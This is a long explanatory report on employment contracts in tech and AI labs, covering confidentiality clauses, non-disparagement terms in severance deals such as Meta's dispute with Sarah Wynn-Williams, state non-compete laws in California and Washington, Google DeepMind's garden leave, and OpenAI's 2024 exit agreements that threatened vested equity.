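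NLRB prosecutors have since withdrawn allegations, in a separate case against Apple, that the company broke the law by imposing confidentiality rules, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Insurance Journal attributes the claims to the activist Janneke Parrish, whereas Engadget's *US labor board drops allegation that Apple's CEO violated employees' rights* attributes them to Gjovik and adds that the agency kept some of its other allegations. Gjovik (2026) alleged in *NLRB Charge Cover Letter* that Apple had violated the 2025 settlement and imposed new unlawful restrictions.

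A March 2026 memo from the NLRB's Division of Advice, which guides the agency's regional offices, points the same way. The employer's policy treated anything an employee learned at work as confidential, with examples such as financial, marketing and customer information. According to Mondaq's *Loosening The Reins?*, the Division concluded that, given these examples, reasonable employees would not think the policy stopped them from discussing their pay or working conditions. The memo is not binding. Apple's intranet definition also came with examples, mostly about products and finances, so it might well have passed the same test.

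### When secrecy works like a non-compete

The 2022 ruling against Google reflects a wider argument, set out in *Loosening the Confidentiality Straitjacket*, that broad confidentiality clauses can make it hard to change jobs. Courts are more lenient with these clauses than with non-competes, but an engineer whose clause covers most of what she learned in her last job may be afraid to do her next one properly. The new employer may also decide not to hire her, to avoid a lawsuit. A non-compete would have expired after a year or two and covered a limited area, while the confidentiality clause applies everywhere and never expires.

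The Note therefore suggests that courts examine broad confidentiality clauses as they do non-competes, or enforce them only for information that trade-secret law already protects. It draws on the work of law professors Camilla Hrdy and Christopher Seaman, who proposed in 2024 that employers should have to show that a confidentiality agreement does not act as a non-compete.

The argument that NDAs keep people in their jobs is strongest for very broad clauses, and the evidence is weaker for ordinary ones. Using a Payscale survey of employers, Balasubramanian and colleagues found that firms with only an NDA were about seven percentage points more likely to call retaining staff a major concern than firms with none of the four restrictions. The difference was barely significant, and it lost significance after adjusting for size, industry and state. Firms that used all four restrictions were about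 eight points less likely to call retention a major concern than firms with only an NDA. If an NDA alone held people as firmly as a non-compete does, firms that use it would probably worry less about losing staff. These are associations, however, and firms with sought-after staff may be more likely both to worry and to use NDAs.

Employers have a reasonable case for wanting broad wording. To enforce a confidentiality clause, a company has to prove that the worker misused its information, and Balasubramanian and colleagues note that secret misuse is hard to prove. Dana could warn her new colleagues against a design that her old company had tried and dropped, and there would be no record of the conversation. A secret is also hard to recover once a competitor has it.

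But difficulty of proof is a better argument for non-competes than for broad definitions. A broad definition makes it easier to show that the dropped design was confidential, but not that Dana mentioned it. A company can much more easily see that she has joined a competitor, which is what a non-compete forbids. The stronger argument for broad definitions is that nobody can list in advance every fact that will matter. A failed test, for example, may seem worthless until a rival is about to spend a year repeating it.

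The Note replies that trade-secret and intellectual-property law already protect the most valuable information, and that firms write broad clauses because courts let them. This is convincing for office gossip and pay, but less so for failed tests, because the company would have to go to court to find out whether they qualify as trade secrets. A narrower clause could cover failed tests and still exclude pay, public information and general skills. That would meet most of the objections without exposing much that a company needs to protect.

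### What AI labs ask new hires to sign

Google is an AI lab, so the agreement in the court record is direct evidence of what one lab has asked new employees to promise. The plaintiffs received it in 2013 and 2014, and Google may have changed it since. Google DeepMind's staff in Britain work under British contracts, which may differ.

The exit agreements that came to light in the 2024 dispute over OpenAI do not show what staff had promised when they joined. Google's wording does not show what OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI ask new hires to sign. Those companies probably all require some confidentiality, but how broadly they define confidential information and what exceptions they allow could vary a good deal.

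If a lab used Google's definition, it would cover the results of an unpublished safety test, the size of a training run and the knowledge that a particular training method had failed. Trade-secret law would probably protect knowledge of the failed method anyway, since it could save a competitor months of expensive computing. A researcher's sense of which methods are promising, built up over several years at the lab, is harder to classify because the lab could call it know-how while she could call it part of the skill that makes her employable.

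In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, she could cite *Brown* to argue that a clause stopping her from using this skill elsewhere is void. That argument would help her if she wanted to move to another lab. It would help much less if she wanted to publish the safety test, because it rests on her right to work, and the Google employees who relied on it did not win their claims about speaking out.

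## Non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements

Companies usually ask workers to keep secrets at hiring, but they usually wait until they let workers go to ask them not to criticize the company, normally as part of an offer of severance pay. Workers who accept usually also sign a general release and agree to keep the terms secret.

### What each side gets

Most American employers don't have to pay severance, so the worker hasn't already earned the money on offer. Suppose the route-planning company lays off Dana, who earns $15,000 a month, and offers her three months' pay if she agrees not to criticise it. If she refuses, she gives up the $45,000 but keeps her final pay cheque, her vested shares and her freedom to criticise the company. At OpenAI, according to Piper, refusing also put vested equity at risk.

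The release protects the company against lawsuits. One startup founder, in an online discussion of AI labs' severance terms, explained why companies also want silence. A dismissed employee can damage a company's reputation by telling their side of the story, and the company often can't reply without revealing confidential facts about other staff or inviting new legal claims. Keeping the terms secret also stops other employees from demanding the same payment.

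Critics point out that these agreements can also harm people outside them. When a founder of the payments company Wave acknowledged that its severance depended on not criticizing the company, a man who had recommended Wave to job seekers for years said he felt betrayed. Wave had paid former employees, who were best placed to correct him, to stay quiet. He objected most to combining the clause with secrecy, because former employees then can't even explain why they won't answer a question. One former Wave employee replied that he would not talk about his time there at all, rather than mention only the good parts. That is honest, but a listener who doesn't know about the clause may misread the silence.

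A company that drops the clause on its own may also find it harder to recruit. If nine employers pay for silence and a tenth doesn't, job seekers will hear complaints only about the tenth.

A worker's freedom to refuse depends on money and time. One person Wave laid off negotiated a change to the clause. She later said that she could afford to lose the severance and had learned from her mother, a lawyer, to read contracts before signing. The man who would rather not discuss Wave also objected to the clause, but the company referred him to someone else, and he seems to have run out of time and signed.

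Meta has the largest count of people accepting such terms. Between August 2022 and February 2023, the company offered a separation agreement to 7,511 non-supervisory American employees, and 7,236 of them, or 96%, signed, according to TechRadar's *Court rules Meta's mass layoff severance agreements were illegal*. Meta offered extra severance pay and benefits in exchange. The agreement also barred signers from discussing wages, working conditions and its own terms, Sherwood News reported. The high acceptance rate could mean that nearly everyone thought the deal was good, or that few people who have just lost a job can turn down several months' pay.

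### How often the clause appears

In July 2021 Matt Drange of Business Insider published a review of 36 agreements that tech workers had shared. They included hiring and separation agreements from companies ranging from Facebook, Google and Apple to small startups, according to an excerpt in Tech Worker Handbook's *Non-Disclosure Agreements (NDAs)*. Every separation agreement had a non-disparagement clause, and some of the confidentiality terms never expired. Business Insider also asked 50 companies for their wording, but only five provided it or answered questions.

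Drange found the clause in every separation agreement he reviewed, but the sample was small. If half of the 36 documents were separation agreements and he had drawn them at random, finding the clause in all 18 would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with about 15% of separation agreements lacking one. The sample was not random, because workers volunteered the documents. People who send a contract to a reporter writing about secrecy probably have one that bothers them, so the review may contain too many harsh agreements. Workers under the strictest secrecy terms may also have been too worried to share theirs, which would bias the sample in the opposite direction. Companies ignore many press enquiries, so we can infer little about the contracts of the 45 that did not reply, but without their replies Drange could not check his sample against a wider one.

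In Fortune's *Non-disparagement agreements aren't gag orders, but they are fairly standard during layoffs*, Amy Spurling, who runs a company that sells software for staff perks and has over two decades of HR experience, called the non-disparagement clause very standard. "I've never seen a release agreement that didn't include it," she said. She advised laid-off workers below management level to sign and take the money unless they saw a red flag such as a non-compete.

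The startup founder had received two severance templates, one from the HR arm of a leading Silicon Valley investor and one from a leading law firm. Both contained a non-disparagement clause and a secrecy-of-agreement clause, as did the top three search results for a severance template. A small company may copy such a template without anybody deciding to silence former staff. The founder also gave percentages for how many startups use each clause, but a chatbot had produced them, so they are not evidence of how common the clauses are.

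A contributor to the internal forum of Y Combinator, a startup investor, wrote that the major Silicon Valley law firms usually put a non-disparagement clause in their template separation agreement but not in the agreement new hires sign. The contributor considered such a clause in a hiring agreement a warning sign. This is a second-hand remark from an unnamed person, but it is consistent with what Spurling and the founder reported.

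Legal disputes have identified a few companies without relying on volunteers. Besides Meta, they include Twitter, which made severance conditional on non-disparagement in early 2023, according to Lisa Bloom, a lawyer for 100 of its laid-off workers (Fortune, 2023). Sherwood News reported that the NLRB filed a complaint against SpaceX in March 2024 over similar agreements, and described such clauses as widespread in tech. PEN America, which campaigns for writers' freedom of expression, said that companies across the sector widely use them to suppress information the public should have. Neither Sherwood News nor PEN America gave a count.

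All of this evidence is about people who received a separation agreement, and many leavers never receive one. Wave, for instance, did not ask people who resigned without severance to promise anything. Suppose 100 people leave a company in a year, of whom 70 resign and sign nothing and 30 receive an agreement with the clause. If 96% of those 30 accept, as at Meta, about 29 of the 100 leavers are bound, even though every separation agreement the company uses contains the clause. The share would be much higher in a year of mass layoffs. There seems to be no representative survey of ordinary leavers to replace these invented numbers.

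### Narrow and broad wordings

The narrowest non-disparagement clause would forbid only false statements. It would add little to defamation law, under which truth is a complete defence.

The law firm's template goes further by covering "false, disparaging or derogatory" statements, so a true remark can breach it. But it applies only to statements made to the media, industry groups, financial institutions, and the company's current or former employees, consultants, clients and customers.

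Facebook, now Meta, used much broader wording in its 2017 severance agreement with Sarah Wynn-Williams, its director of global public policy. The clause, which she reprinted when she later sued the company (Wynn-Williams, 2026, *Complaint*), barred "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments to any person or entity" about the company, its staff, its products, its management or the circumstances of her departure.

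The table applies the three wordings to remarks that Dana might make.

| Dana's remark | False statements only | Law firm's template | Facebook, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling a customer, falsely, that the app sells location data | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Telling a reporter, truthfully, that the app crashes often | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Telling her sister, truthfully, that her manager was rude | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |

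Companies outside Silicon Valley use broad wording too. Prime Communications, a telecom retailer, gave departing employees a clause it meant to be "as broad as possible", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce.

The exceptions in these clauses can be narrower than they look. Facebook's agreement allowed good-faith opinions and comparisons with competitors in the course of her later work, provided that they used no confidential information and were not disparaging. The last condition removes most of the freedom the exception gives. She could have told a new employer that its product suited a customer better than Facebook's, but probably not that Facebook's was bad.

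Spurling told Fortune that non-disparagement agreements usually don't cover systemic discrimination or illegal conduct. Workers can't rely on an agreement's wording alone for this protection. Meta's layoff agreements had a savings clause, a general sentence meant to preserve workers' legal rights. In July 2024, a labour-board judge held that the clause did not go far enough and found the non-disparagement and confidentiality terms unlawful, according to the law firm LCW. Meta said it would appeal. CDF Labor Law's *Non-Disparagement Severance Clause Restrictions Persist In The Second Trump Administration, For Now* (2026) explains that the board's limits on such terms still stood in mid-2026.

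Some clauses bind both sides. Spurling recommends that workers ask for this, since a company that wants no criticism should be willing to offer the same. Facebook's promise to Wynn-Williams was narrower than hers. She had to avoid critical comments to anyone, while the company agreed only not to issue disparaging internal or public statements or press releases about her. Because that covered only statements the company formally issued, an executive could have criticized her privately to a recruiter without clearly breaking it.

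Neither the Facebook clause nor the law firm's has an end date. A time limit would be easier to justify for non-disparagement than for confidentiality, since the manager Dana complains about may have left the company within a year or two. Meta invoked its clause against Wynn-Williams about seven and a half years after she signed.

Non-disparagement clauses also differ in the penalty for a breach. Meta is seeking $50,000 from Wynn-Williams for each alleged violation, along with other damages and any profits she made, according to PPC Land. The $50,000 is a claim for liquidated damages, a sum the parties set in advance so that the company doesn't have to prove how much a particular remark cost it. Meta says she accepted a $780,000 payout in 2017, according to *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* (Eslinger, 2026). At $50,000 each, sixteen violations would cost her more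 than that payout.

### Whether companies enforce the clause

Lawsuits over these promises seem to be rare. Peter Rukin, a lawyer who represents employees, says in the Tech Worker Handbook that tech companies typically don't sue over NDAs, and that in his cases the employee usually brings the claim. Omar Ochoa, a plaintiffs' attorney in Texas, told Fortune that monitoring former employees and taking them to court usually isn't worth the money, so the agreement works more as a deterrent. He added that companies are more likely to act against executives, or when the breach is severe or a large sum is at stake.

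Wynn-Williams's case meets all three of Ochoa's conditions. She worked for Facebook from 2011 until the company fired her on 24 August 2017, and she signed the severance agreement two weeks later. In March 2025 she published a memoir, *Careless People*, in which she criticises Mark Zuckerberg and other executives, describes Facebook's attempts to enter China, and accuses her former boss, Joel Kaplan, of sexual harassment.

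She alleges that Facebook required her to sign before it would let her keep her healthcare coverage or repay more than $300,000 she had spent on executives' travel and other business costs. If that is right, Facebook departed from the ordinary bargain by using money it already owed her, as well as money it was offering, to get her to sign. She says it never repaid the expenses. Her dismissal also cost her 13,167 unvested stock units, which she values at about $8 million today, but she would have lost those whether or not she signed.

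As the book came out, Meta sought an emergency order in private arbitration, which the severance agreement required for disputes. Wynn-Williams did not take part in the hearing. She says Meta sent the notice to an email address she had not used in years. The emergency arbitrator found that Meta was likely to succeed in its claim. According to The Washington Times (2025), he ordered her to stop disparaging the company, even with remarks she believed to be true, stop promoting the book, halt its distribution as far as she could, and retract earlier criticism.

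The order barred the author from promoting the book but could not stop its sale, because the publisher, Macmillan, had never signed the severance agreement. Macmillan told Fortune (2025) that the order had no effect on it and that it would keep promoting the memoir. Every non-disparagement clause has this practical limit, since it binds the person who signed it but not a newspaper or publisher that repeats what that person said.

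Meta has overstated what the emergency order decided. Engadget's *Meta is trying to stop a former employee from promoting her book* quoted Meta spokesperson Andy Stone as saying that the order affirmed that a "false and defamatory book should never have been published". But the arbitrator did not rule on whether the book was accurate, and under the clause he did not need to. In June 2026 Meta said that an arbitrator had ruled that Wynn-Williams broke the agreement, though the emergency order found only that Meta would probably win. Wynn-Williams argues that Meta cannot deny what she wrote, while Meta calls the book inaccurate and several former colleagues have publicly disputed it. Stone's statement also accused her of deliberately concealing the project. That comes close to breaking Meta's own promise not to disparage her, although Meta could answer that it was defending itself against her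 book.

In 2025 labour-law experts told KQED that they expected Meta's effort to fail. More than a year later the order was still in place, and Meta was asking for sanctions over her public appearances. Her complaint says that company representatives photographed her at her events, and that she never mentioned Meta or the book at any of them. At the Hay literary festival in Britain in 2026 she sat through a panel discussion without speaking. Meta still objected, because the other panellists were critics of the company, according to her lawsuit as reported in ABC News' *Former executive sues Meta over attempts to 'silence' her memoir, 'Careless People'* (2026).

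She asked a federal court in June 2026 to lift the order and void the severance agreement, arguing that she had signed under duress. She also says she relied on Meta's public statements. The company announced in 2018 that it would stop forcing employees to arbitrate sexual harassment claims, and she says it later promised not to use non-disparagement terms to prevent discussion of unlawful conduct at work. Much of her book is about other subjects, such as China, so these statements might not have covered all of it even if Meta had kept to them. A former employee who wants to speak is safer with a signed release from the clause than with a general announcement.

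On 4 September the judge ruled that she had waived her challenge by "thoroughly" taking part in the arbitration for over a year before suing (Atkins, 2026, *Ex-Facebook Exec Must Arbitrate Memoir Publicity Fight*). The court did not decide whether the clause was valid. The arbitration agreement therefore mattered as much as the non-disparagement clause. It let Meta obtain an order quickly and in private, and kept the dispute out of court, where a judge might have been more reluctant to restrain someone's speech.

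The arbitrator planned a full hearing for October 2026, according to CzechCrunch's *Šířila Facebook po světě, pak popsala temnou stránku Zuckerberga*, which argues that Meta's strictness has only strengthened the story of a company silencing its critics. Such publicity gives other companies a reason not to sue. In early December, Wilkins (2026), in *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets*, described the former employee as still under the order. Wilkins wrote that the employee made the non-disparagement promise when she joined Meta, but the employee's complaint dates it to the severance agreement.

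Wilkins also quoted her Guardian essay from the week before. In it, she wrote that she now rehearses sentences before saying them, worries about which word will bring the next legal letter, and often starts to say something and stops.

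## Non-compete clauses in California and outside it

Unlike a non-disparagement clause, a non-compete restricts where former employees can work. Courts in most American states will enforce non-competes in at least some circumstances, but California courts will not.

### California's rule

Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids contracts that keep anyone from a lawful profession, trade or business. The ban is more than a century old, and many people see it as key to Silicon Valley's rise, according to GeekWire's *Non-compete ban stirs optimism and uncertainty in Washington state*. Baker McKenzie's *Don't miss California's new noncompete notice requirement* explains that a 2008 ruling, *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen*, settled that even a narrow non-compete with an employee is void unless it fits an exception in the statute. For example, a clause that keeps a California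 employee from joining one named rival for three months is void.

Two laws strengthened the ban from 1 January 2024, restating the old rule and adding new duties for employers, according to Devitt, Costello and O'Donnell's *California Doubles Down on its Noncompete Prohibition* (2024). The California Legislature's *AB1076* wrote the 2008 ruling into section 16600 and made it unlawful to put a non-compete in an employment contract. Previously, the main consequence of including one was that a court would not enforce it. Now it is an act of unfair competition, and a court can order the company to stop and to pay restitution, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Further Bolsters Its Prohibitions on Noncompete Agreements* (2023). The companion law, SB 699, lets employees sue, even over contracts they signed outside California.

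California's *Business and Professions Code section 16600.1* also required employers to notify anyone whose contract had a void non-compete clause. Employers had until 14 February 2024 to write individually to current staff, and to former staff who had worked for them after 1 January 2022. Baker McKenzie advised companies to check their equity award agreements too. Employees with no non-compete in their employment contract may still have accepted one in an equity agreement.

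The letters addressed employees' common but mistaken belief that such clauses were enforceable. It's hard to know how well they worked, because the best surveys of who has a non-compete predate the 2024 laws.

### Why workers sign void clauses

In the 2017 Payscale surveys, 32.7% of computer and mathematical workers reported having a non-compete, the highest rate of any occupation. The rate for all workers was 22.1%.

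If companies used only enforceable clauses, hardly any Californians would have a non-compete. Balasubramanian and colleagues checked this by comparing California, Oklahoma and North Dakota, where non-competes were void, with the rest of the country. The table covers all occupations and leaves out people who did not know what they had signed. The firm columns count only clauses that a firm uses with all its staff.

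| Restrictions | Workers, non-competes void | Workers, other states | Firms, non-competes void | Firms, other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the four | 33.8% | 38.9% | 16.4% | 23.5% |
| An NDA only | 28.1% | 25.6% | 30.2% | 24.7% |
| Any other combination | 20.3% | 17.4% | 30.6% | 29.1% |
| All four, including a non-compete | 17.8% | 18.1% | 22.8% | 22.7% |

Counting every combination of restrictions that includes a non-compete, 23.2% of workers in the three states had one, compared with 24.3% elsewhere. *Understanding Noncompetition Agreements* (Prescott, Bishara and Starr, 2016), which reports an earlier national survey, found that an employee in California seemed just as likely to have a non-compete as one in Florida, where courts are much more likely to enforce it.

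Some Californians may have mistaken a promise not to solicit customers for a non-compete, but that can't be the whole explanation, because companies reported the same pattern. About 33% of firms in the three states said they used non-competes with all their staff, compared with 32% elsewhere.

Balasubramanian and colleagues did not test why companies use void non-competes, but they point to research showing that these clauses still deter people from leaving. They add that a company can include another term with a similar effect. Dana's contract might, for example, require her to repay a bonus if she joins a rival, so leaving would cost her money without a court having to order her to stay.

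Convenience is probably another reason companies include non-competes in California contracts. A company with offices in several states may give everyone the same contract, knowing that the non-compete is useful in Seattle but not in San Francisco. The nearly identical shares of workers with all four restrictions inside and outside California fit this explanation. Companies that tailored their contracts to California would have removed the non-compete and kept the other three restrictions, but they had little reason to do so before 2024.

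NDA-only contracts are slightly more common in the three states where non-competes are void, at 28.1% against 25.6% elsewhere. The additional NDAs seem to go to people who would have signed nothing in another state, since the share of workers with no restrictions is five points lower in these three. The table gives weaker support to the idea that employers use NDAs because they can't use non-competes. If they were substituting one for the other, fewer workers in these states would have all four restrictions, but that share differs by only 0.3 points.

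One possible reason is that California employers know their employees can leave for a rival at any time, so they ask for confidentiality even in jobs where a company in Texas would not. Another difference between the states, such as more cautious employment lawyers in California, could also explain the gap. California's many technology jobs don't explain it, because the gap was 2.8 points after the researchers adjusted for occupation, industry and other characteristics.

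### Amazon and Microsoft in Washington State

Washington State is the best American comparison with California, because it has a large technology industry and has allowed non-competes for well-paid staff. Amazon has used them widely there and elsewhere. Prescott and colleagues cite a 2015 news report that Amazon made even temporary warehouse workers sign 18-month non-competes.

The people Amazon is known to have sued were far more senior. In 2017 it went to court to keep Gene Farrell, a vice president at its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), from working at the software startup Smartsheet for 18 months. A court commissioner temporarily barred him from starting the job (Darrow 2017, *Judge Bars Former Amazon Exec From Working at Competitor Startup*). GeekWire reported that two years later Amazon tried to keep a sales executive named Moyer out of Google Cloud for 18 months and asked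 the court to stop him from selling to current or prospective AWS customers. A judge limited his role at Google, according to a headline on GeekWire's *non-compete agreements* page. In its case against Brian Hall, who also left for Google Cloud, Amazon asked the court to block him from editing keynote speeches and slides for a Google conference, GeekWire reported.

Amazon could bring the Hall case because he met the conditions of a 2019 Washington law. The law voids a non-compete unless the employee earns more than $100,000 a year, a threshold that rises annually, and the employer discloses the terms by the time the employee accepts the job. A company that lays someone off can enforce the clause only if it pays their base salary while the clause applies, minus what they earn elsewhere. The law does not require a company to pay someone who resigns during that period. Courts presume that a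 non-compete longer than 18 months is unreasonable, though the Washington State Attorney General's Office notes that an employer can overcome that presumption with clear and convincing evidence. Amazon's 18 months is the longest term it can ask for without that evidence.

*Amazon Breaking Wash. Noncompete Law, Workers Say* (Lamm, 2024) reports on a proposed class action by lower-paid warehouse and retail workers who accuse Amazon of imposing non-competes that Washington law forbids. In spring 2026, GeekWire reported that a class action against Amazon was due for trial that year and that both sides had asked the judge to decide it before trial. It also noted that Amazon, particularly its cloud unit, had recently become less inclined to sue over non-competes.

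Microsoft is subject to the same state law as Amazon, but in June 2022 two of its executives, Pannoni and Coleman, announced in *Microsoft announces four new employee workforce initiatives* that it would remove non-competes from its American contracts and would not enforce existing ones. Both changes excluded Microsoft's "most senior leadership (Partners and Executives)", according to the announcement as quoted in HRD's *Microsoft ditches non-compete clauses, enhances pay transparency*. This was a real change for ordinary engineers. For senior leaders, the difference from Amazon is smaller than it looks, since an executive of Farrell's rank might well fall within Microsoft's exception.

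### Washington's ban and the failed federal rule

Washington will ban almost all non-competes from 30 June 2027. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 1155* (2026), which the governor signed in March, will void them whatever the employee's salary, including those already signed. Until the ban takes effect, the 2019 law applies, and Amazon can still try to enforce a well-paid engineer's non-compete.

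Washington's new law resembles California's 2024 amendments. It prohibits an employer from threatening to enforce a non-compete or telling workers that they are subject to one, and it requires notices to affected current and former staff by 1 October 2027. A worker who wins a case receives at least $5,000 plus legal costs. Any term that makes people repay or forfeit compensation because they took another lawful job also counts as a non-compete, so a Washington company could not cancel an engineer's shares because she joined a competitor. Because the definition covers penalties for working elsewhere, it would not clearly apply if the company cancelled her shares because she refused to promise to stay silent.

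Confidentiality agreements remain lawful, as do promises not to solicit customers or staff, within limits. Victor Menaldo, a political scientist at the University of Washington, told GeekWire that employers may respond with NDAs that cover far more people and information than the old non-competes did. NDAs are more common in California, which gives his prediction some support, but many companies there had kept their non-competes anyway. Washington's penalties should make keeping them less attractive. Stephen Willey, a Seattle litigator, expected the ban to have little effect on Washington's technology industry.

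Washington acted partly because a national ban had stalled. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, adopted a rule banning non-competes nationwide. It estimated that about 30 million people had one and that the rule would raise workers' earnings by an average of $524 a year. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that the ban would harm the economy. A federal judge in Texas blocked the rule, so the law still differs from state to state. Faegre Drinker's *Washington State Bans All Noncompete Agreements Effective June 30, 2027* (2026) lists California, Minnesota, North Dakota and Oklahoma as the other states with bans.

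### Google DeepMind's paid leave

The clearest reports of non-competes at an AI lab come from Google DeepMind in Britain, which has no equivalent of section 16600. In April 2025 Business Insider reported, citing former employees, that the company was holding some departing staff to non-competes of up to 12 months and paying them during that time. Under this arrangement, which British employers call garden leave, employees stay on the payroll but do not work. HR Grapevine's *Google gives departing AI staff up to a year's paid leave* (2025) summarised the former employees as saying that the company enforced the clauses routinely. Google told Business Insider that it used them selectively. Both accounts could be true if the clauses apply to few people but the company rarely waives them.

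TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* reports that the company's noncompete clauses mainly affected people on important projects such as Gemini, Google's main AI model, and that they bound some senior researchers for a full year. The clauses barred them from joining rivals including OpenAI and Microsoft. One former employee said a year was "forever in AI" and asked, "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?"

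On paper, these terms are milder than Amazon's, since they last at most 12 months instead of 18 and come with a salary. The salary covers living expenses but doesn't solve the problem the former employee described. A researcher who spends a year away from the newest models may return with outdated knowledge, and that is probably part of what Google is paying for. A confidentiality clause can't do this, because it only stops her from revealing what she knows.

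This evidence doesn't show how many people were on leave, and the accounts come from former staff with a grievance. There is no sign that Google dropped the practice in 2026. A Google executive made a promise to staff that October, but it concerned the lifelong non-disparagement clause, not non-competes.

### Industry or jurisdiction

Google's hiring agreement, made public in a California lawsuit over its confidentiality rules, had no non-compete, while its AI researchers in London had non-competes of up to a year. This is close to a controlled comparison, because the parent company and industry are the same but the law is different. It is imperfect because the California agreement dates from 2013 and 2014 and covered ordinary employees as well as people with valuable secrets. But Google could not have enforced a non-compete against a researcher in California, however valuable her secrets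 were.

Industry affects who signs a non-compete more than state law does. Computer workers were about twice as likely to have one as people in food preparation (32.7% against 16.9%), whereas workers in states with and without a ban were almost equally likely to have one. State law does affect whether an employer can enforce the clause. In Washington, Amazon could get a court to keep Farrell out of his new job. A Californian who ignores the same clause mostly risks a threatening letter, and since 2024 the company that sends one also takes a legal risk.

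Companies still make choices within what the law allows, as Amazon and Microsoft did under the same Washington statute. It is hard to judge a lab's attitude to its staff from its California contracts, because a lab that has no non-competes there is obeying the law. The contracts that California labs give their staff in London would be better evidence, because the labs can choose whether to include non-competes there.

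## OpenAI's exit agreements and the threat to vested equity

OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so it could not use non-competes to keep its researchers from joining rivals. But until May 2024, it told departing employees that they could lose their vested equity unless they signed an agreement that included a promise never to disparage the company.

Piper (2024) revealed the terms of OpenAI's exit agreements on 17 May in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. Five days later, Vox published the main documents from a leak of hundreds of pages. The threat to vested equity came from the combination of an equity agreement, a termination letter and a general release, and is hard to see from any one of them alone.

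### The equity agreement of April 2023

OpenAI's employees held profit participation units rather than ordinary shares. The National Law Review's *Musk v. Altman and the New Economics of AI Executive Compensation* (2026) describes these units as capped instruments linked to profits. The rules for them are in OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC*, dated 10 April 2023. Another OpenAI company managed Aestas, the holding company for OpenAI's equity.

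A quarter of each grant vested after one year, and the rest vested in equal monthly amounts over the next three years. An employee with 4,800 units who resigned after two years would have 2,400 vested units and lose the rest, as would happen at most startups.

The employee then had 60 days to sign a general release, giving up her legal claims against the company. If she missed the deadline, OpenAI would also cancel her 2,400 vested units, effective from the day she left, and she would have to return any profits it had paid out on them since then.

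This section of the agreement required a release of claims and did not mention criticism of the company. But the release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company". The agreement set a few limits on what OpenAI could demand, such as protecting the employee's right to sue over later events, but none concerned speech. OpenAI could therefore refuse any release that lacked a non-disparagement clause. An employee might have argued that she had agreed only to a plain release, and that the words "form and substance" did not let OpenAI add a new promise. There seems to be no ruling on that argument.

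The agreement also let OpenAI buy back a former employee's units at any time, whether or not she wanted to sell, for cash equal to their fair market value. She would get something, but the amount would depend on how OpenAI valued units that had no public market. The manager also decided who could take part in tender offers, how much they could sell and at what price. Employees could not transfer their units without the company's consent, so in practice they could get cash only through those tender offers.

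Vox also reported that OpenAI could cancel the vested equity of any employee it dismissed. The wording is narrower, because dismissal alone was not enough. OpenAI had to find "Cause", decide in good faith that the person's continued membership would be materially adverse to its interests, or rely on one of a few technical grounds, such as too many people sharing ownership of one member's stake. The difference would not have reassured a critic much, because OpenAI would decide what counted as materially adverse.

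Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the agreement three times, once for the manager and twice on behalf of members.

### The letter and the release

In 2024, OpenAI sent a resigning employee a letter confirming her last day. The letter's fifth paragraph required anyone with vested units to sign a release of claims within 60 days in order to keep them (OpenAI, 2024). The rest of the letter covered routine matters such as expenses, laptops and health insurance.

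The general release was a separate document. In exchange for it, OpenAI offered no severance and agreed that the employee "will retain all equity Units, if any, vested as of the Termination Date". Piper wrote that when she read this passage, she knew OpenAI had crossed a line that many people in tech consider close to sacred.

In return, the employee gave up her legal claims and made several promises. She would not make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The clause had no time limit. It covered more listeners than the law firm's severance template, but it was milder than Facebook's 2017 clause, which covered any critical comment. A former OpenAI employee who complained to a friend about a weak research paper could at least argue that she had not meant to harm the company's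 reputation, but she would have had to argue it before a private arbitrator, with her equity at stake.

She also promised to keep the terms secret "now and forever". She could tell her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant, spouse or partner, parents and children, but she was liable if any of them repeated the terms. Piper reported that even acknowledging the agreement was a violation. The clause covers the agreement's "terms" and does not expressly mention its existence, so a former employee might have been allowed to say that she had signed something. But she could hardly have explained why she was refusing to comment, since the promise not to disparage was one of the terms.

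If OpenAI proved that a former employee had broken these promises, it could claim damages and legal fees and take back whatever she had received under the agreement, including equity. Signing to save her units therefore did not fully secure them, because a careless interview ten years later could put them at risk again.

Under exceptions in the release, employees could still file charges with state and federal agencies, give them information, obey court orders, discuss sexual harassment and exercise their rights under federal labour law. They had to give up any money from an agency's action on their behalf, a type of waiver that whistleblowers raised with the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2024. None of the exceptions covered journalists, outside researchers or the public.

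The release also restated the employee's duty of confidentiality. It defined proprietary information to include know-how, strategies, policies, staffing, contract provisions and "philosophies", and she needed written consent from the chief operating officer to use any of it. The confidentiality agreement she had signed on joining also stayed in force. So even after OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clause, it could still forbid a former employee to describe most of what she had seen at work.

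Someone probably adapted the release from a template without checking it closely. It mentions "portfolio companies" and "founders", as an investment firm's contract would. It also refers to non-competition obligations in the agreement, although the agreement contains none and California law, which governs it, would void them. But the passage offering the employee her own units refers to OpenAI's particular kind of equity, so a template alone doesn't explain that passage.

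### Seven days to decide

Vox found two cases in which the exit papers, including the general release, expired if the employee did not sign within seven days, although the equity agreement gave departing employees 60. When one employee asked for another week to have the papers reviewed, an OpenAI representative replied that the release "requires your signature within 7 days". When a second employee asked for two more weeks, another representative said that not signing "could impact your equity" and that the company was "just doing things by the book".

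A week is short even for a severance offer. OpenAI's release also waived age-discrimination claims, and the law gives older workers 21 days to consider such a waiver. A 45-year-old who signed the seven-day version might therefore have kept her right to sue over age discrimination, though OpenAI may have used a different version for older employees.

Most former employees gave in, according to Vox. One former employee refused the first version and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped telling him that it could cancel his units and instead warned him that if he did not sign, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events", meaning he could keep his units but not sell them.

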